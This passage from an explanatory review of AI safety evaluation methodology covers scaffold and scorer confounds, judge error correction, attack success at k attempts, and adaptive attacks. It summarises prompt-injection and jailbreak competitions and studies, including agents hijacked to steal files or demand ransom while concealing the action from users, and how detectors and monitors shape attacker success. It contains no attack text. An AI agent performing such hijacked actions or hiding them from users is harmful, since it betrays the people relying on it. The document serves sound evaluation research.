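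Anyone who sends multiple-choice questions through a scaffold like this will see the loss. The loss is weak evidence that a deployed agent would be more biased, because users rarely supply a list of answers. But agents can lose information in the same way. If a user forbids an action and the scaffold leaves the ban out of a sub-task, the worker cannot obey it. In these runs, words from the benchmark's general instructions did reach every worker. Gringras recommends that auditors check which safety instructions reach each call instead of assuming that they all do.

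The critic also changed BBQ scores by making the models more cautious, even when the answer was available. With the critic, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the passage doesn't contain the answer and "unknown" is correct, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage contains the answer.

The wording of the review instructions alone can produce such a change. In a follow-up with 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and varied only these instructions. The strictest instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by 1.0 to 22.6 points compared with the mildest.

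### Multiple-choice and open answers

Since removing the options had such an effect, Gringras wrote 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form and gave them to five models. The table shows the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
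| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The models did better with open answers on the three safety tests. They did worse on general knowledge, perhaps because recognising a correct answer is easier than recalling it. The result for the ten questions about AI is almost uninformative, since the interval for the difference runs from −16 to +15 points.

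The scoring method changed along with the format, so these differences do not isolate the effect of the format. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while a language model judged the open answers using separate rules for each test. A lenient judge would produce the same pattern as a safer model. An audit of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient verdicts, but a language model also did the audit.

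Gringras also reports that the format can change which model scores best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple choice, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but with open answers Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0%. These results come from 70 questions. In the main experiment, which used 500 multiple-choice questions, Opus already led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5%. The format clearly affects the two models by different amounts, but the reversal may come from the choice of questions.

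### When the scaffold does the work

A benchmark can also give every model the same score because the models have almost nothing to do. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download pages of trade records from a faulty data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit a clean table. On the published leaderboard, agents running on Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8.

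The scaffold retried requests, removed duplicates and submitted the table, leaving the model to fill in a template. The scorer checked the table's format, the agent's description of the table and the log, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A table of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct table, and an empty table with a tidy description scored 0.648.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues changed the scaffold alone, the scorer alone, and both together. Their new scaffold left all the decisions to the model. Their new scorer used F1, which combines *precision* (the share of submitted records that are correct) and *recall* (the share of correct records that the agent submitted).

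F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Seven models each ran five times on a task with duplicate records. The table shows the lowest and highest average score among them.

| | Original scorer | Comparison with the correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold does the work | 0.987 for all seven | 1.000 for all seven |
| Model does the work | 0.000 to 0.948 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

With the original scaffold, all seven models submitted identical tables, so a better scorer could not separate them. With the new scaffold, the models' submissions differed, but the original scorer scored them inaccurately. It gave GPT-5 only 0.768 for fully correct records and Llama-3.3-70B 0.523 for entirely wrong ones. Both changes were needed to show which models had done the task.

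The repaired test separates the models only coarsely, since four tied at 1.000 and two at zero. The new scaffold also requires the model to write out the entire table at once, so the score partly measures the ability to copy long tables. Llama-3.3-70B collected about 83% of the records when the scaffold wrote the table, but submitted nothing usable when it had to write the table itself. On a task with 750 rows, the limit on output length capped F1 at 0.26 for some models and 0.46 for others.

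Whether the original scaffold is a flaw depends on whether the claim is about the product or the base model. Suppose an email assistant asks the user to confirm every message before sending it. If the users in a test reject every malicious message, the attack success rate will be zero with any base model. That is a fair result for the product, but equal scores would be no evidence that the base models are equally safe.

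Scorers that check only the form of a submission appear to be rare. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues classified the scorers of nine benchmarks and found only one of this kind, in ComtradeBench. Most of the others compared the final answer or the final state of the system with the correct one. However, five of the nine classifications are based on reading the code, not on running the scorer on false submissions.

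### Four tasks out of fifteen

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues also tested whether scaffolds matter on τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. They ran three models in each of its four scaffolds, once on each of 15 retail tasks. Switching scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 0.267, which they take as evidence that τ-bench scores don't depend on the model alone.

GPT-4o completed ten of the 15 tasks with the tool-calling scaffold and six with ReAct. It succeeded only with tool calling on six tasks and only with ReAct on two. If the scaffold made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time (p = 0.289). A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rate (tool calling minus ReAct) runs from −8 to +61 percentage points.

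The figure is also the largest shift among three models and six pairs of scaffolds, so chance has probably inflated it. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an unchanged scaffold, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. They acknowledge this noise and the lack of statistical significance, and present the numbers as estimates rather than a test. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models, which suggests a real effect, but the models faced the same 15 tasks, so their results are not independent.

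If the true difference were as large as 0.267, about 50 tasks would be enough to detect it with 80% power. The retail part of τ-bench has 115 tasks. Five of these count as solved if the agent does nothing, because the correct outcome requires no database change and no particular answer.

### Errors in reading the answers

Some scoring errors are ordinary programming mistakes. In a side experiment with commercial agent frameworks, Gringras used a program that looked for a single capital letter in each response. It counted the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that..." as a choice of option I. Agents built with OpenAI's framework tended to write long responses, while those built with CrewAI usually gave just a letter. Fixing the bug reduced the gap between the two frameworks from 48 points to 15.

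Even a scoring program without bugs involves choices that can change the result. Llama 4 often discusses several options before answering, so its measured accuracy in one version of BBQ was 76.7% when the program took the first answer in the text and 93.0% when it took the last.

Keywords are a poor way to detect refusals. Gringras compared a keyword rule with a language model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on XSTest and OR-Bench. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the model judge with the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the rule flagged leaks of harmful information in 39.3% of the map-reduce cases examined, while the model judge flagged them in 4.4%.

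A second model, Opus 4.6, agreed with Gemini's verdicts in 94.7% of the records checked. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate, because two judges can make the same mistakes.

### When a judge errs more on one system

Suppose attacks truly succeed in a share α of runs. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it correctly flags. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags as successful. Out of all runs, TPR × α are successes that the judge flags and FPR × (1 − α) are false alarms. The average attack success rate (ASR) that the judge will report is their sum:

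expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time for each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These rates imply the following results for 100 runs of each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
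| Successful attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
| Failed attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged wrongly | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The judge misses more attacks on A and raises more false alarms on B. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference because it combines the two kinds of error. With about 100 runs per system, the 14-point gap would already be statistically significant.

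If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the order of the scores is right on average but the gap shrinks:

expected gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

At B's rates, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6 points. For safe systems, false alarms can outnumber the real successes. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of only 5%, true rates of 1% and 3% would appear as 5.9% and 7.6%, so a system three times as vulnerable as another would get a similar score.

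Chouldechova and colleagues collect signs that real judges err more often on some responses than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often marked a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Other studies found that language models acting as judges favour their own outputs, and that reported success rates vary with response length. Attack methods can also cause uneven errors. Some add strings of nonsense that confuse the model, and a judge may mistake the resulting gibberish for compliance.

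### Correcting for known error rates

If the evaluator knows both error rates, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for B it gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

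The correction removes bias but increases random error. Dividing by TPR − FPR, which is 0.6 here, multiplies the standard error by 1.67. With 100 independent runs of system A, the standard error rises from 5.0 to 8.3 points. Restoring the original precision would take 2.8 times as many runs.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the error rates as well, usually by having people label a sample of runs. If the sample contains n₁ successful and n₀ failed attacks, and the test itself has n runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

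[ASR(1 − ASR)/n + α²·TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]/(TPR − FPR)²

With 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures, the standard error for system A is 10.6 points, and the 95% interval is about ±21 points. Even with unlimited test runs, the interval would be ±13 points, because the labels limit the precision. If A and B have separate labels, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be about ±29 points. An evaluator who wants to detect small differences may gain more from a more accurate judge than from more runs.

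The labels have to come from the system under test. Applying the judge's error rates on A to B would give B a corrected ASR of 73% and widen the false gap. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report a judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. The correction also becomes useless as TPR approaches FPR, because the judge's verdicts then carry no information. For very safe systems it can give a negative rate, which means only that the true rate can't be distinguished from zero with the available data.

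### A good score for always answering "unsafe"

A scoring formula can mislead even when every verdict is correct. R-Judge, in which a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, uses F1 for the "unsafe" label as its main score. Wang and colleagues calculated the score a model would get by answering "unsafe" every time.

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe, a share π of 52.7%. Such a model would catch every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, because that is the share of its answers that are right. Its score is therefore

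F1 = 2π/(1 + π) = 1.054/1.527 = 0.690

This beats five of the 21 models with valid results, which scored between 0.30 and 0.57 even though they distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The same empty strategy would score 0.947 in a test where 90% of the records were unsafe.

F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, so two of the real models scored about the same despite making very different errors. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of them and called nearly everything unsafe, yet its F1, calculated from its published rates, is also about 0.70. A monitor built on Llama-3.1-8B would raise an alarm at almost every harmless action, while one built on o3-mini would miss nearly half of the unsafe ones.

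*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model gets right. It separates o3-mini, which scores 0.76, from Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 0.52. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. Reporting both shares separately is better still, because a missed attack and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful.

### Outputs that cannot be scored

Agents sometimes produce output that the scorer cannot read, such as a badly formatted tool call. Evaluators can drop these runs, count them as safe or count them as failures. Let v be the share of valid outputs and s the share of attacks resisted among them. The share resisted across all runs lies between

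v × s and v × s + (1 − v)

so the range is as wide as the share of invalid outputs. Wang and colleagues scored InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection, in all three ways. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores of 12%, 32% and 74% appeared earlier, the result is close to meaningless. The choice can also matter for models with mostly valid outputs. The table shows the percentage of attacks that three OpenAI models resisted.

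| Model | Valid outputs (of 300) | Invalid outputs dropped | Counted as successful attacks | Counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 248 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 89.6 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| o3-mini | 300 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.1-nano ranks first and o3-mini last if the evaluator drops invalid outputs or counts them as safe, but the entire order reverses if the evaluator counts them as successful attacks.

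Scaffolds can also change the number of invalid outputs. In Gringras's experiment, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers were unreadable with map-reduce, against 0.3% when it answered directly. On these tests, Opus loses 14.7 points with map-reduce if unreadable answers count as unsafe and 10.7 if they are dropped. Gemini 3 Pro with ReAct loses 1.6 points under the first rule and gains 0.6 under the second.

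AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and Wang and colleagues point out that this counts a failed attempt as safe. A weak model can therefore look safer than a capable one that is equally willing to attempt the task. Feng and colleagues avoided much of this problem by scoring only tasks whose harmless version the agent can complete.

The right way to treat a crashed run depends on the claim. An agent that crashes has done no harm in that run, so a company testing a finished product could reasonably count the run as safe but also as a failure to do the job. For a claim about the model, the crash is missing data, because another scaffold might have repaired the faulty output and carried out the attack. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the scores and check whether the ranking stays the same under the other two rules.

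## How the number of attack attempts changes the score

An attacker who fails once can often try again. Some evaluators allow one attempt per scenario, while others allow ten or two hundred. This choice can change which of two systems looks safer, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

### From one attempt to many

*Success at 1* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and *success at k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. Suppose that each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

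success at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, the attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63% chance within a hundred.

A benchmark score averages this quantity over scenarios, so it depends on how p is distributed across them, not only on the mean of p. Extra attempts raise the score most where p is small but above zero. They add little where attacks nearly always work and nothing where attacks never work. For a given mean p, success at k is therefore highest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable.

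For two attempts, the effect of the spread has a simple form. If p̄ is the average of p and ρ is the intraclass correlation between attempts on the same scenario, then

success at 2 = p̄ + (1 − ρ) × p̄(1 − p̄)

The higher ρ is, the less the second attempt adds.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses "at k" for the share of harmful requests on which *all* k attempts succeed, rather than at least one. This share is the average of pᵏ, so it falls as k grows. It suits an attacker who needs an attack to work every time.

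### How a ranking reverses

In a hypothetical comparison, attacks on system A succeed half the time in a fifth of scenarios and never in the rest, while attacks on system B succeed 5% of the time in every scenario.

| Attempts per scenario | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 18.8% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 19.4% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 20.0% | 92.3% |

B looks twice as safe as A after one attack attempt but far less safe after fifty. Both rankings are correct because the scores measure safety against different numbers of attempts.

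The ranking of attack methods can also reverse as the number of attempts increases. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two jailbreaking methods on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. The method that did worse with one attempt per request did better with 15, and with 1,000 it succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the other method.

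Reversals between recent models are less clear. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that try to make a model give a plausible but wrong answer about a document. A single attempt succeeded 15.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.2% against GLM-5.3. Within three attempts, the rates were 33.0% and 35.7%. With about 1,400 tasks per model, both gaps could be due to chance.

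Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. In a test of agents that operate a computer screen, attackers had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.8, 7.14% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned before acting and 6.21% when it did not. But attackers succeeded at least once in seven scenarios with reasoning and nine without, so the two measures rank the settings in opposite order. The scenario counts differ by only two, so this reversal is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

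A browser test in the same system card shows a pattern closer to that of A and B. Attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and both models reasoned before acting but had no additional safeguards. Attempts succeeded four times as often against Opus 5 as against Claude Sonnet 5 (3.70% against 0.93%), but they succeeded at least once in only slightly more scenarios (11 against 9). Opus 5 had about four successful attacks against it in each of those 11 scenarios on average, while Sonnet 5 had 12 in total across its nine. With more attempts per scenario, attackers might therefore have succeeded in more scenarios against Sonnet 5 than against Opus 5, but the data are not enough to tell.

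### One sample against the best of 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one method far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues (not the Huang of the leaderboard analysis) had tested their jailbreaking method against an established one on Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 89% for theirs and 31% for the established one. They generated one response per harmful request with the established method. With their own, they generated eight responses in each of 49 model configurations and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The comparison therefore cannot show which method is better.

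Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per request in each configuration to see how much repetition alone contributes. Success at 1 stayed at about 20% in most configurations, but success at 49 rose with the randomness of the model's word choice. More randomness lowered p for many requests and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. The average p hardly changed, but many more requests had some chance of succeeding within 49 attempts.

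They also tested the simplest possible attack, repeating the harmful request unchanged. It succeeded within 50 samples on 83% of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B. Chu and colleagues had earlier reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, using about 50 attempts, and below 60% for most of the others. The judges differed, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Chu and colleagues' baseline allowed one attempt per request and succeeded 31% of the time, so a method that did no better than repeating the request about 50 times would still have looked effective against it.

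These models date from 2023, so the figures do not show how safe current models are. But the counting error does not depend on the model, and an evaluator can avoid it by giving the baseline as many attempts as the attack.

### Repeated attacks on agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes a public competition held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents running on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The average success rate was 12.7% when counted by user session and 100% when counted by type of harmful behaviour, because participants got every model to show every type at least once. This includes the most robust model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, which according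 to Gray Swan failed in only 1.47% of chats.

The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models. A single query produced a violation on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. The organisers tested up to 100 queries, but the rate was already close to 100% for most models at ten. These attacks had already worked in the competition, so the rates describe agents facing proven attacks, not typical attempts.

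Later models withstood more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Anthropic has since replaced the competition's benchmark, on which its models scored at or near the maximum, with a newer one built from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

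In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, repeated identical attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks written for that model had already raised the success rate from 11% to 81% on one set of tasks. CAISI tested repetition on five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25.

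The table compares such results with what the formula would give if every scenario had the same p.

| System and test | Success at 1 | Attempts | Measured success | If all scenarios were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
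| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |

In every row the measured rate is lower, because vulnerability is uneven across scenarios. Scaling up a single-attempt score would overstate the danger from a persistent attacker, but reporting only that score would understate it. Similarity between attempts can also slow the rise in the success rate as attempts increase. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates of one attack, independently drawn variations and attacks that adapt to earlier failures produce different curves.

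### Matching the attempts to the threat

The number of attempts to allow depends on what the attacker can do. The table compares systems A and B under four threats, assuming that attempts are independent and that each target resembles a randomly chosen scenario.

| Threat | What to measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent visits one poisoned web page once | Success at 1 | 10% | 5% |
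| An attacker tries one target ten times | Success at 10 | 20% | 40% |
| An attacker tries ten targets once each | Chance of at least one success | 65% | 40% |
| An attacker keeps trying one target, but each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack | Chance of success before detection | 13% | 10% |

When a user's agent reads a poisoned page once, the relevant risk is success at 1. But the page's author may have tried many versions on a private copy of the agent before publishing one. In that case, the evaluator should allow many attempts during the search and score the chosen version on a single run.

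An attacker who can keep sending messages to the same agent calls for a larger k. Real attackers may have fewer attempts than test attackers, since, as Anthropic notes, repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Suppose that each failed attempt leads to detection with probability d and that detection ends the attack. The chance of success before detection is

p/[p + (1 − p)d]

With d at 10%, this gives 18% for system A and 34% for system B. With d at 50%, A is again the more vulnerable system, as in the last row of the table. An evaluator who knows something about the monitoring around an agent can therefore use that knowledge instead of choosing an arbitrary k.

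In a mass campaign, the attacker makes many attempts but may reach each target only once. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) gives the example of the same malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. The expected number of victims is 1,000 times the average p, or about 100 for system A and 50 for system B, so success at 1 is the right basis for comparing the damage. If the outcomes were independent, at least one victim would be practically certain for both systems. But every inbox receives the same text, so the outcomes may be correlated. Correlation would not change the expected number of victims, but it would make both zero victims and a very large number of victims more likely.

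### Estimating success at k

Running each scenario n times and using the share of successes as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ underestimates success at k on average. If the true p is 5%, success at 10 is 40.1%, but the estimate from 20 runs averages 33.6%. The main reason is that 36% of such samples contain no successes, and the formula then gives zero.

Chen and colleagues introduced an unbiased estimator in 2021 for tests of code generation. If c of the n runs succeeded, it is

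estimated success at k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no success. With one success in 20 runs, half of the possible sets of ten leave it out, so the estimate is 50%, compared with 40% from the obvious method. The evaluator calculates this for each scenario and then averages over scenarios.

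The estimator requires at least k interchangeable runs per scenario. If the attacker learns from each failure, the tenth attempt is not equivalent to the first, and the evaluator has to repeat the whole sequence of k attempts. If the evaluator stops at the first success, c/n overestimates p. But the share of scenarios broken by attempt k is still a valid estimate if the evaluator makes at least k attempts on every scenario that remains unbroken.

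Making more attempts per scenario does not make up for testing few scenarios. In Anthropic's coding test, attackers made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with reasoning, 8,000 in total, and succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. If the 40 scenarios were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts would still run from 20% to 48%.

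Judging errors also accumulate as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks and its errors are independent, a system that attackers never break will appear broken in about 40% of scenarios after 50 attempts at each. Some of the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues measured by repeating requests may have come from such errors. When k is large, evaluators should check each flagged success, especially in scenarios that have only one.

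*EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before testing and reporting the results for all of them, so that an evaluator can't report only the number that gives the most favourable result. VentureBeat (2026) compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success against its model grew with repeated attempts. It still matters what the reported rate counts. In Anthropic's account of its browser defences, the attacker has 100 attempts per environment, but the reported rate is a percentage of the attacks that the model encountered, so it doesn't measure the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts.

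### Predicting beyond the runs available

Directly measuring how often at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds takes at least 1,000 runs per scenario. With only 100 runs, an evaluator cannot reliably distinguish a scenario where attacks never work from one where p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%. A scenario with p = 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. Predicting the result at 1,000 attempts from 100 runs therefore requires an assumption about the lower tail of the distribution of p, meaning how many scenarios have a very small p.

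*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains why this tail controls the result. For a single scenario, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Across a benchmark, the easy scenarios break first and the remaining ones have smaller and smaller p, so scenarios break more slowly as k grows. If enough scenarios have p near zero, the share of unbroken scenarios falls only as a power of k. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the paper's data, because every harmful request succeeded within the available attempts and there was no such tail.

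Feng, Liu and colleagues assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large k, the unbroken share is then roughly proportional to k^(−α), where α describes the lower tail. They estimate α from n runs per scenario and extend the measured result to N attempts:

predicted success at N = 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^α

If success at 100 attempts is 60% and α is 0.4, the predicted success at 1,000 attempts is 84%. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, predictions from 100 runs were off from the measured success at 1,000 by 1.7 points on average. Predictions made by putting the observed shares into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ were off by 12.0 points.

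The prediction fails if the assumed tail is wrong. A Beta distribution has no scenarios with p exactly zero, so it implies that an attacker with enough attempts will eventually succeed in every scenario. When *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to another attack, a single Beta did not fit, and the model needed a separate group of requests on which attacks never succeed. For System A, a Beta distribution with the same mean and variance of p predicts a success rate of about 59% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 20%.

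Developers face a related problem when a model will receive far more queries than they can test. If query i has probability pᵢ of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure over n different queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A few unusually dangerous queries can account for most of this chance, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates p for each test query and extrapolates from the ten highest values. The paper used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time, while forecasts from a simpler model fitted to all the values were too low 72% of the time. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and the experiments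 did not include attackers who adapt.

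## How much the result depends on the attacker

Two attackers with the same number of attempts can get very different results against the same agent. An adaptive attack is a search in which the attacker tries attacks, sees how the agent responds, and modifies the most promising ones for the next round. The result depends on the search's starting point, its budget, and the skill of the person or program running it. A second search against an unchanged agent can find an attack that the first one missed.

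### Why a measured rate is a lower bound

If an evaluator counts a scenario as broken when the attacker finds at least one working attack, a stronger attacker with the same access could repeat everything the first one did and try more. It would therefore break the same scenarios and perhaps others. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is thus a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could reach, as long as the judge has counted no false successes. A low ASR may mean that the agent is hard to attack or that the search was weak.

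One system may have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than another only because it faced a stronger attack. If two systems are equally vulnerable and any single search has a 40% chance of breaking a scenario, one search per scenario against the first system gives an ASR of about 40%, while three independent searches per scenario against the second give about 78%.

The argument does not hold for the success rate per attempt, because a thousand failed attempts by beginners would lower that rate without making the agent any safer.

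### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported ASRs near zero, using fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted existing attack methods to each defence, spent far more effort on them, and reached an ASR above 90% against most of the 12. In their view, a test of this kind cannot prove that a defence is robust, only that a strong attempt to break it failed.

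The results don't show how often real attackers would succeed. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of their searches used a detector's confidence score, which an outsider may not be able to see. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, and they warn against ranking the defences by these results.

Part of the study compares an automated search with people in a competition of over 500 participants. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, within 800 queries each. At least one participant succeeded in every combination, but that result pools the attempts of many people, while the search had a single run per combination. Three participants tried all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent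 searches would do much better, because the results varied a lot between runs.

The same competition shows that success per attempt can be misleading. Participants attacked one task with and without a detector called PromptGuard. For five of the six models, the share of successful submissions was higher with the detector, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Since a detector that blocks suspicious text is unlikely to make attacks easier, the two versions probably attracted different people, or participants reused attacks that had worked on the other version. The organisers also gave prizes for the shortest successful attack, which encouraged people to keep submitting variations of what already worked.

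### 271,588 attempts by 464 people

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, published in March 2026, also reports success per attempt. Its data come from a competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. In it, 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used general tools in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15 and operated a screen in 8. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

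After removing exact duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. These rates exclude a pilot round that used four of the scenarios.

Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The overall success rate is about 3% of all attempts if every unsubmitted attempt counts as a failure, or 13% of the 67,634 submitted attacks, which leave out attempts that participants had already given up on. Neither rate is the probability that a typical real attack would succeed.

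The attempts are also far from independent. The 50 most active participants account for about 88% of the activity. Successful attacks also spread between models, because participants could adapt them. The organisers found five groups of nearly identical successful attacks, and in four of them, every attack came from a single person. The largest group has 63 attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. For several models, successes came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach that participants then reused.

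The competition is statistically equivalent to one with at most 64 equally active attackers, even assuming that the top 50 made about 4,800 attempts each and the rest shared the remainder equally. With that many attackers, an intraclass correlation of 0.01 between one person's attempts would make the confidence interval for the overall success rate more than six times as wide as the usual formula gives. The published 95% interval for agents with general tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, allows for almost no difference between attackers.

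Effort also varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. The organisers argue that the ranking still reflects the models, because most models faced between 130 and 160 people and the order stayed largely stable during the competition. But when a few people do most of the attacking, models that face similar numbers of people may still face different levels of skill and effort. Uneven effort could easily explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), but it is unlikely to explain the seventeenfold gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

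Haiku and Sonnet also ran with different settings. The organisers switched off thinking, the reasoning a model does before it acts, for all models except Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2. A comparison of Haiku with Sonnet therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of thinking. The organisers later tested only Kimi K2 both ways, and replayed attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. That result is weak evidence about how thinking affects the other models.

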